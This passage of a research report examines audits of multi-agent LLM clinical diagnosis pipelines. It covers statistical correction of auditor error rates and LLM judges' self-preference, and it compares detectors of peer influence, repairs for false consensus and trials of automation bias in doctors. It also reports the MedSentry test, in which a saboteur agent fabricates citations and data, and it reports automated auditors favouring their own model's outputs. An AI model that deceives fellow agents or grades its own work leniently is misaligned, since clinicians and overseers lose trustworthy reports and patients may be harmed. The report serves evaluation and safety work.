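That calculation pools all ten failure modes, which differ a good deal. For overridden minorities, 14 of the 20 positive labels were right and none of the 20 negative labels was wrong. The corrected rate is 0.0375 × 0.70 = 2.6%, which is lower than the flagged rate of 3.75% instead of higher. But finding no errors in 20 negative labels is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, so the 2.6% is very uncertain. The table below applies the same correction to four failure modes, with approximate 95% ranges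 that reflect the small label samples.

| Failure mode | Steps flagged | Positive labels right | Negative labels wrong | Corrected rate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats its initial view | 86.9% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75% | 57–84% |
| Synthesiser trusts a role instead of evidence (first synthesis) | 35.3% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 23% | 15–34% |
| Agent misstates a fact or image | 10.4% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16% | 9–34% |
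| Synthesiser overrides a correct minority (first synthesis) | 3.75% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2.6% | 2–16% |

Repetition remains very common after the correction. Misstated facts may be considerably more common than the auditor reported, and the rate of overridden minorities is barely known. The two first-synthesis rows are also approximate because the experts' samples came from every round, and predictive values change with how common a failure is.

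For a rare failure, most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged steps, so the clinicians should spend most of their time on those. If they reviewed 300 unflagged synthesis steps and found no overridden minority, the top of the range in the last row would fall from 16% to about 4%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses sensitivity and specificity instead:

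true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This version still works if failures become more common, as long as the automated auditor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It needs estimates of both from a sample that wasn't selected by the auditor's own labels, such as a random set of steps. With the estimates from the balanced sample of 400, it would give a failure rate of −20% for the overridden minorities. It can also require a lot of human labelling. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a flagged rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled cases, even with unlimited machine labels.

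According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In principle, auditors can reuse one set of human labels for several models, but only if the automated auditor treats those models alike.

### When the auditor is also one of the agents

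Gemini-3-Flash, the automated auditor, was also one of the models that Zhu and colleagues audited, so it may not have treated all the models alike. It could have been more lenient towards answers in its own style. It could also have misread an X-ray when acting as an agent, then accepted the same misreading when acting as the auditor.

The results for image questions do not rule out this suspicion. The table shows how accurate each model's teams were and how often the auditor flagged a misstated fact or image in their cases.

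| Model behind the team | Image cases flagged | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 80% |
| GLM-4.6V | 34% | 79% |
| Qwen-3VL | 58% | 71% |

The first three models had similar accuracy, but the auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, flagged GLM-4.6V about four times as often as itself. It may favor its own work, but it may also describe images more carefully, or GLM-4.6V may describe more of each image and so have more chances to make a mistake. On text questions, the auditor flagged GPT-5.2 slightly less often than itself (1.1% of cases against 1.6%), which is some evidence against a general preference for its own work. Zhu and colleagues report the experts' check by failure mode but not by audited model, so it doesn't settle whether the auditor has such a preference.

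Research on models that grade answers gives good reason to check. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told who wrote them. The main measure compares how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

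Both terms of the measure use the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

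Hiding the models' names made almost no difference. On a subset of questions, the preference was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. It stayed about the same when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria. The models probably respond to features of the text, such as its style or the kinds of evidence they would have used themselves.

These results have two limits for anyone auditing traces. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is not yet known whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' rankings are closer to clinical opinion. A preference in rankings also may not carry over to other kinds of judgement. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, so an auditor that gives yes-or-no labels could be either lenient or harsh towards its own model.

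Image-reading models can have similar preferences. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that such models favoured their own outputs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing so relatively strongly, and that models built on Qwen tended to favour one another. The pattern isn't universal, though. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B. Llama and Mistral models showed no preference for their own families.

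Choosing an auditor from a different company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that function like them. Accurate models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, as the previous comparisons of exam answers showed.

Comparing the automated auditor with clinicians separately for each audited model is more reliable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies the same principle to scores by measuring the gap between a judge's score for its own answer and a separate "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. For traces, the comparison should test whether the auditor misses a larger share of clinician-confirmed failures when its own model made them. If the hospital uses two automated auditors, clinicians should check some of the steps where the auditors agree as well as those where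 they differ, because both auditors may have missed the same failure.

### Three ways to detect influence

Reading a trace is only one way to find out whether an agent adopted its peers' answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues compared three detectors on their contagion experiment, in which scripted peers gave an agent a wrong answer. The "gate" flags a case whenever it finds agreement. The "judge", a model from the same family as the agents, reads the transcript of the discussion. Private re-query flags a case if the agent agreed with its peers in the discussion but gives a different answer when asked again alone.

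Each cell in the table gives precision, recall and false-positive rate, in that order. Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is another name for sensitivity. The false-positive rate is the share of unaffected cases that the detector flags.

| Material | Gate | Transcript judge | Private re-query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.38 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.93 / 0 | 0.68 / 1.0 / 0.11 |
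| Written X-ray reports | 0.35 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.93 / 0 | 0.54 / 1.0 / 0.18 |
| Intensive-care data in tables | 0.71 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.96 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 1.0 / 0.22 |
| NIH chest X-rays | 0.56 / 1.0 / 0.94 | 0.56 / 1.0 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.13 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 0.54 / 1.0 / 0.81 | not tested | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.21 |

The gate is useless as a detector because it flags nearly everything. The judge did best on exam questions and written reports, but its task there was probably easier than it looks. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that the agent didn't give when it worked alone. An agent that agreed with its peers had therefore changed its answer, and the judge only had to detect the agreement.

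On the chest X-rays, the peers always gave the wrong reading, and the agent sometimes gave the same reading without them. The judge had to distinguish an agent that misread the film by itself from one that followed its peers. Either agent might write "no consolidation", and the judge's prompt didn't include the film. The judge gave the same labels as the gate on all 35 NIH films. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing film and not to the shared model family. They did not test a judge that could see the film, so it's unclear how much that would help. In an audit of the pneumonia pipeline, a model checking the radiology agent should receive the X-ray itself.

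Private re-query compares the agent with itself, so it doesn't depend on reading the film correctly. The design of the text and table tests guaranteed perfect recall, so that result is not evidence of quality. The figures for X-rays are more informative, though the MIMIC-CXR row covers only the 91 cases that the agent had read correctly alone. On all 417 cases, precision fell to 0.48 and recall to 0.64, with a false-positive rate of 0.16. A later run on these films gave different results in about half the cases.

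Some of the auditor's false positives on text may be cases of real peer influence. To measure false alarms, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues added cases in which both peers gave the correct answer, and counted any flag there as a mistake. But a flag means that the agent gave a different answer when asked alone, so its peers may have corrected it. Such a flag is a false alarm for someone looking for harm, but it is correct for someone who wants to know whether "3 of 3" represents three independent opinions.

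Private re-query also can't detect errors that the agents share for other reasons. In the case of the man with heart failure, the internal-medicine agent would probably diagnose pneumonia again when asked alone, because its summary still leaves out the diuretic. The detector would then miss the false consensus.

### Precision when few cases are affected

The precision of 0.88 on the NIH films depends on how common adoption was in the experiment. The agent had adopted its peers' wrong reading in 19 of the 35 cases, or 54%. In a working pipeline, the share is likely to be much smaller, and precision falls with it:

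precision = recall × share affected ÷ (recall × share affected + false-positive rate × share unaffected)

If 5% of cases are affected, and recall stays at 0.79 and the false-positive rate at 0.13, the detector flags about 40 of the 50 affected cases in every 1,000. It also flags about 124 of the 950 unaffected cases, so only about 24% of its flags are correct (its precision).

The 24% precision estimate is itself rough, because the false-positive rate comes from 2 false alarms in 16 unaffected cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 36%, which would put precision between roughly 54% and 10%. At 24%, a clinician who reads only flagged traces would find a real case in about one of every four, compared with one in 20 if she picked traces at random. The detector would therefore be useful for choosing which traces to read, although most of its flags would still be wrong.

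## Changing the pipeline to reduce false consensus

When an audit finds false consensus, the right repair depends on the cause. Telling the internal-medicine agent to be more critical may stop it from copying its peers, but it can't recover information about a missed diuretic if none of the agents received it.

| Repair | Failure it targets | Tested on, in the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Agent assigned to dissent | Agents agree without discussing the case | Exam questions |
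| Critical instructions and warnings | An agent adopts its peers' wrong answer | Exam questions, written X-ray reports |
| Sealed first answers | An agent adopts its peers' wrong answer | Mathematics and science questions |
| New communication layout | One bad agent misleads the others | Harmful requests written for the test |
| Models from different companies | Agents share a model's errors | Written-up cases |
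| Re-reading the source data | An error in the summary reaches every agent | Proposal only |
| Fixed rules | A known warning sign gets lost | Proposal only |
| Sending disagreement to a clinician | The synthesiser hides a conflict | Proposal only |

None of these tests took place in clinical use.

### An agent assigned to dissent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of agents that settle on an answer with hardly any debate. They define a silent agreement failure as a wrong diagnosis that agents reach without meaningful discussion, criticism or checking. The table shows how common silence was on hard questions in two existing systems and in their own, which includes a dissenting agent.

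| System and questions | All answers reached silently | Wrong answers reached silently |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, licensing exam | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MDAgents, licensing exam | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| With dissenter, licensing exam | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| MedAgents, research abstracts | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents, research abstracts | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| With dissenter, research abstracts | 11.0% | 14.3% |

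In the two older systems, the two columns show that silent agreement was about as common among wrong answers as among answers in general. In MedAgents on the licensing exam, it was slightly less common among wrong answers. Statistical tests did find a link between silence and error for both systems (p of about 0.02), but these percentages suggest that the link is weak. So although Wang and colleagues conclude that silent agreement is the dominant type of failure in these systems, a repair that makes agents talk more hasn't necessarily made them more accurate.

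The dissenter is called the Catfish Agent, after a story about fishermen who put a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. A moderator agent first grades the question as basic, intermediate or advanced. On a basic question, the dissenter criticises the moderator's draft answer. On an intermediate one, it joins the team with an assigned specialty and challenges the others when they agree on weak grounds. On an advanced one, it moves between teams and chooses its own specialty. Its tone ranges from a gentle question to a blunt challenge, depending on how quickly and uncritically the others agree. Discussion of an intermediate question can't end in agreement until two consecutive challenges have failed to produce real disagreement, although it still stops when the rounds run out.

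With GPT-4o as every agent, accuracy on the hard licensing-exam questions was 36% without the dissenter and 50% with it. Accuracy was 39% when the dissenter was placed only with the moderator, 44% when it was only in the team, and 45% when it was in both places but its tone was not adjusted. Silence on intermediate questions fell from 21 of 34 to 6 of 35. The two sets of questions differ slightly because the moderator graded between 30 and 43 questions as intermediate, depending on the run.

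Simpler methods came fairly close to the team with the dissenter. On the same set, GPT-4o alone scored 32%, or 41% when it criticised and revised its own answer, and a workflow designed by automated search scored 48%. On one of the other collections, the self-revising single model beat the team with the dissenter, 34.2% to 28.8%. The dissenter also adds model calls to every case, and the other agents can ignore its objections. In one example, the moderator received a reasonable objection but kept its wrong answer.

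### Whether forced dissent overturns correct answers

The 14-point gain is a net figure. On 100 questions, the dissenter could have corrected 14 answers and introduced no errors, or corrected 24 and introduced 10. The accuracy tables in *Silence is Not Consensus* don't separate corrections from new errors. The difference matters because the questions were hard, and a team that starts at 36% accuracy has more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose.

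net gain = share wrong × share of those corrected − share right × share of those spoiled

Suppose a dissenter corrects 25% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong (invented rates). In a team that starts at 36% accuracy, the dissenter would raise accuracy by 12.4 percentage points (0.64 × 0.25 − 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.124). In the pneumonia pipeline, which starts at 84%, the same dissenter would lower accuracy by 4.4 points (0.16 × 0.25 − 0.84 × 0.10 = −0.044).

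*Unanimously Wrong*, the earlier study of repeated answers from one small model, gives both rates, though for contrary documents instead of a dissenting agent. At those rates, challenging its 746 unanimous licensing-exam answers, of which 100 were wrong, would change 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers would presumably still be wrong. Challenging every unanimous answer could therefore easily do more harm than good, even if most right answers stayed the same.

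A safer design would show the doctor the dissenting agent's objection without letting it change the recommendation. The doctor would then have more to read, and many of the objections would be mistaken.

### Instructions and warnings

Adding a line to an agent's prompt is easy and can reduce false consensus. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this on 120 hard exam questions with scripted peers who gave a wrong answer. The agent adopted that answer in 64% of cases when it had no instruction about how to treat the discussion, and in 12% when the prompt framed the discussion as a critical review. The same framing reduced adoption from 74% to 28% on a second set of exam questions and from 72% to 37% on written X-ray reports.

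A plain warning that peers may be incorrect had a smaller effect than the critical framing. On the hard exam questions, the warning reduced adoptions from 64% (about 77 cases) to 37% (44 cases), while the critical framing reduced them to 14 cases.

These are large effects, but the scripted peers were always wrong, so an agent that rejected every peer's answer would have scored a perfect 0%. The experiment doesn't show whether either instruction also makes agents reject correct peers. In the pneumonia pipeline, such an instruction could lead the internal-medicine agent to dismiss an accurate X-ray report. The tests with correct peers described earlier would measure how many helpful changes an instruction prevents.

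The results may not carry over to other models or wordings. In general-domain debates between agents, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tested a prompt that offered a payoff for correct answers, but the prompt did not reduce switches from right to wrong answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) proposes a finer control that lets the developer set how agreeable each debater's persona is. Too little agreeableness would presumably make agents ignore good advice again.

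### Sealed first answers

Sealing means that each agent commits to an answer before it sees anyone else's, and the software counts or displays that answer whatever the agent says later. The audit log already needs these first answers, but to reduce false consensus they must also affect what the doctor sees. In the Catfish Agent system, the other agents gave independent first diagnoses on intermediate questions, yet most of those discussions still ended in silent agreement when the Catfish Agent wasn't there to dissent.

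The best evidence for keeping agents apart comes from outside medicine. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave ten copies of a small language model hard problems in mathematics, science, logic and accounting. In one condition, the copies debated by reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers over three rounds. In another, each copy received a similar prompt to revise but saw only its own previous answer. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debate, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Exposure to just two peers was enough to produce high conformity.

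The vote also discarded correct answers. In the worst configuration, the share of problems that at least one copy solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the team got right. This is a good reason to show the doctor every sealed answer and not only the winner. The models were far smaller than those a hospital would probably buy, with seven or eight billion parameters, and they had no specialist roles.

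In the pneumonia pipeline, the internal-medicine agent would still need to see the X-ray findings, with the radiology agent's diagnosis withheld, to give a useful first answer. Sealing first answers also prevents agents from correcting one another before they answer, and it doesn't reduce false consensus caused by a shared model or a shared summary.

### Changing who talks to whom

A less drastic option keeps the conversation but removes some of the links between agents. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) compared four layouts of five GPT-4o agents. In a shared pool, every agent reads from and writes to the same record. In a centralised layout, a leader collects the messages and gives the verdict. In a layered layout, each layer passes its work to the next, and in a decentralised one, agents exchange messages over a network with no leader. The researchers then replaced one agent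 with a saboteur that invented citations, fabricated data and pretended that other professionals agreed.

A language model graded the responses for safety before and after the replacement, once on the first 100 tokens and once on the full text. The two scores fell by 2.6% and 2.7% in the decentralised layout and by 8.7% and 9.6% in the shared pool, with the layered and centralised layouts in between. Longer discussions made the centralised layout much more vulnerable. Its scores fell by 6.0% and 3.6% after one round, and by 17.2% and 18.7% after three. Adding agents weakened the saboteur's influence in the shared pool, where losses shrank from about 13% with three agents to between 8% and 9% with six.

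These scores are only loosely related to diagnosis. The test measured how safely a team responded to harmful medical requests, and an honest mistake may spread differently from sabotage. The grading also differed by layout. It covered the whole discussion for the shared pool and the decentralised network, apparently including the saboteur's own messages, but only the final summary or verdict for the other two.

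A layout that limits the damage from one bad agent may still do badly when all the agents start with the same error. In the planted-error tests by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, a faulty shared input did the most damage in the densely connected network. The auditor should therefore test a new layout with a single faulty agent and with a faulty shared input.

Limiting the number of rounds is simpler, and the clinical traces give it some support. Zhu and colleagues found that the synthesiser trusted an agent's role instead of checking the evidence in 35.30% of first synthesis steps, 63.23% of second steps and 68.75% of third steps. Part of that rise probably reflects selection, because cases that reach a third round tend to be ones the agents found difficult.

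### Models from different companies

Running agents on different models is meant to reduce the errors they share when they all run on the same one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* with three doctor agents and a supervisor. The doctor agents had identical instructions and either all ran on the same model or each ran on a different one (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

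| Correct diagnosis ranked first | Rare diseases | Complex case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.58% | 32.12% |
| Best team from one company | 36.63% | 35.76% |
| Mixed team | 39.31% | 36.36% |

The mixed team came first in both columns, but by small margins. On the 165 case reports, it got one more case right than the best one-company team. On the roughly 500 rare-disease cases, it beat the best single model by fewer than ten cases. Its advantage was larger when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten counted, at 61.35% compared with 57.06% for the best one-company team. The top-ten result matters for the pneumonia pipeline because it is supposed to show a ranked list.

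Mixing also loses some correct answers. In three of the four case collections, a comparison system was right and the mixed team was wrong in 6.82% to 14.1% of cases. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to agents that agreed on a wrong diagnosis and outvoted a correct one. Some of these losses could be due to chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. The mixed team usually gained more cases than it lost, though against the o4-mini team in one collection it gained as many as it lost.

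The mixed team wasn't always the most expensive, since some one-company teams had longer conversations. But Yuan and colleagues consider the delay from any long conversation a serious obstacle in emergency triage. A hospital using a mixed team would also have to send patient data to several companies and track changes to several models.

### Going back to the source data

More discussion can make an error in the input worse. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that chose the right answer to a pathology question but mistook the specimen label in the image for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the team eventually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking each stated finding against the original material and, if one is wrong, rerunning the pipeline with corrected facts. They did not test whether this fixes the problem.

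In the pneumonia pipeline, every specialist would receive the nurse's notes and medication list along with the summary, and the synthesiser would have to link each finding to an entry in the record. These changes make prompts longer and expose more of the patient's data to each agent. They can also fail, because an agent may not use the record it is given. In another of Zhu and colleagues' cases, the agents re-examined a pelvic CT scan and two specialists kept their answer, but the synthesiser followed the agent labelled as the radiologist. To measure whether re-reading works, the auditor can plant an error in the summary, leave the record correct and count how many agents notice.

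Fixed rules, like the one that flags a high breathing rate in the sepsis example, are more predictable for facts listed in advance. Ordinary software could also compare the medication list with the summary and block the run if the summary omits a lapsed diuretic. A rule's result doesn't change when three agents disagree with it, but a rule can't catch a problem nobody anticipated. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MedGuards* that automated and rule-of-thumb checks for errors in medical text do not generalise well to new datasets, so a hospital should test rules developed elsewhere on its own records.

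### Sending disagreement to a clinician

Zhu et al. and Yuan et al. propose showing conflicts to a clinician instead of letting the synthesiser obscure them. Neither group tested the proposal.

In MedGuards, two agents separately judge whether a clinical note contains an error, and a third decides only if they differ. On one collection of notes, accuracy at detecting errors rose from 69.6% for a single model to 77.0% for the full system. But if the first two agents make the same mistake, the case does not go to the third.

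A clinician who reviews only the cases where the agents disagree would also miss the errors they all share. In the earlier example of 500 invented cases, three agents that often shared an answer were unanimous in 380 cases and wrong in 52 of those. Their majority answer was wrong in 76 cases overall, so sending the 120 split cases to a clinician would give her a chance to correct 24 of the 76 errors. With independent agents, 240 cases would be split, including 48 of the 52 in which the majority was wrong. Escalation therefore works much better when the agents are more independent, but it also takes twice as much of the clinician's time.

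### Retesting after a repair

After a repair, the auditor should run the old pipeline, the repaired one, and a single model using a similar amount of computing on the same fresh cases. The pass marks the hospital signed should stay the same. Where possible, the developer should add repairs one at a time, because a dissenting agent and an instruction to be critical might cancel or exaggerate each other's effects if introduced together. The developer should also freeze the software versions so that the repair is the only change.

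The auditor then counts both the errors the repair corrects and the new ones it introduces. Suppose, in 300 invented cases, the repaired pipeline corrects 24 of the old one's errors and makes 10 new ones. If the repair made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But if three of the ten new errors are missed cases of sepsis, the repaired pipeline may still fall below the pass mark for that hazard. The auditor should also recalculate the share of unanimous answers that are wrong, because a repair can make agents disagree more often without making their agreement more reliable.

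The hospital should accept the repaired pipeline only if it meets every pass mark and does better than the single model on the errors that matter most.

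## Testing clinicians and the pipeline together

Even a repaired pipeline will sometimes be wrong, and its developer will usually point out that a doctor makes the final decision. How much that protects patients depends on how often the doctor notices errors. If the pneumonia pipeline is wrong in 16% of cases and the doctor catches a hypothetical 90% of those errors, wrong advice affects the treatment of 1.6% of patients. At a hypothetical catch rate of 30%, it affects 11.2%. Until someone measures the actual rate, an entry such as "doctor reviews the output" in a hazard table doesn't show how much the review reduces risk.

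A clinician may not read the pipeline's output at all. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text chat, and sent its summary to the clinician before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to look at the summary.

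### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can make a doctor abandon a correct diagnosis. False confirmation is harder to detect because the doctor's answer doesn't change. For example, a doctor who already suspects pneumonia may stop looking for heart failure when the system gives the same diagnosis, even though it hasn't checked that diagnosis independently. The opposite error is rejecting correct advice. A test that measures only one of these errors can mislead, since a doctor who ignores every recommendation shows no automation bias but also rejects the correct ones.

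Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured two of these behaviours in 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a single language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. She judged whether each citation supported the answer and could then change her own. The two measures are:

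adoption = times she switched to the right advice ÷ times she was wrong and the advice was right

resistance = times she kept her right answer ÷ times she was right and the advice was wrong

| Doctor's view of the citations | Adoption of right advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
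| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

CORA's advice helped doctors overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Trusting a well-cited answer was also reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

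The counts are also weak evidence of false confirmation. Doctors were wrong at first in 215 decisions. CORA was also wrong in 44 of those, and none of the 44 ended with the right answer. By the same counts, CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors were with its help.

The study didn't randomise the citations, so a doctor who found an answer convincing may have judged its citations generously. It also asked doctors to rate every source, which they wouldn't do on a busy shift. It is not yet known whether seeing "3 of 3" on a screen affects doctors the way citations seem to.

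### Trials that planted errors

A trial can measure automation bias more directly by giving some doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned such a trial in *Trust or Verify*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

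Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If these scores average all six cases and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three cases. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

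Errors in the advice therefore still affected these doctors despite their training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the participants had it. It also had no group working without a language model, so it measures how much errors in the advice worsened doctors' performance, but not whether they would have done better without the advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. In this trial, 72 AI-trained doctors received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than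 the others (1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the two cues were given together, so the trial can't show which one worked. A hospital should also be careful about copying the traffic light. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes on their own. For the man with heart failure, three more models that read the same faulty summary could well give the pneumonia diagnosis a green light.

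### Which doctors are most at risk

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a marked protective effect from further training in a more recent simulation with 20 radiology residents, though the cases were written descriptions, not images.

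Asking doctors whether the advice helped is no substitute for measuring its effect on their accuracy. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so they could apparently tell that it had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more or less accurate.

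Too little trust also hurts performance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The doctors with access may have fallen short of the model's score partly because they asked it poor questions, rather than because they rejected its advice.

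Only one of the studies of doctors here tested a multi-agent system. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, built a stroke system in which one agent summarises the case, a second reasons through four guideline steps and a third restricts the answer to four treatment categories. Twelve doctors judged 161 patients, with random assignment determining whether the system's advice was available. Treatment decisions were correct 73.1% of the time without advice and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%.

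The design of that comparison is unclear. Yan and colleagues write that a single doctor judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions. Their confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.27 to 3.60) is far too narrow for 161 decisions. It fits about 1,900, roughly what 12 doctors would produce if each read every case. The researchers also planted no errors, and the agents neither debated nor voted, so the study can't show how doctors respond to false consensus.

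### Results from real care

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. Real care adds interruptions, missing facts and patients who may get better whatever the doctor does.

The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a single model, GPT-4o, to check the record as the clinician types. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the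 tool. About one fewer visit had a diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool.

Clinicians with the tool may simply have written better notes, which would make their care look better to a reviewer. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers came from OpenAI, which makes the model. GPT-4.1's reviews of the visits showed a larger fall in treatment errors (22%) than the doctors' reviews did, which is another reason to check automated auditors against people.

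Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published on 26 June (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the tool group.

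Clinicians in the trial also often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. In these clinics, rejecting correct advice was probably a bigger problem than accepting wrong advice. The reverse could be true in an emergency department where the screen shows an authoritative-looking "3 of 3", so both need to be measured there.

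Brodeur and colleagues studied AMIE with 100 adults at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. The study had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, and the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, so the results mix two versions. Google also has two multi-agent versions of AMIE, one for video consultations and one for managing disease over time, which pairs a dialogue agent with a reasoning agent. It has tested both with patient actors. According to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026), Google announced a nationwide randomised study in February. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the plan, but no results seem to be out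 yet.

| Study | System | Participants | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | One model with search | 46 doctors | Not measured |
| Qazi and colleagues, both trials | One model giving advice | 44 and 72 doctors | Not measured |
| Yan and colleagues | Three agents in sequence | 12 doctors | Not measured |
| Korom and colleagues | One model | 106 clinicians | Follow-up calls, no significant difference |
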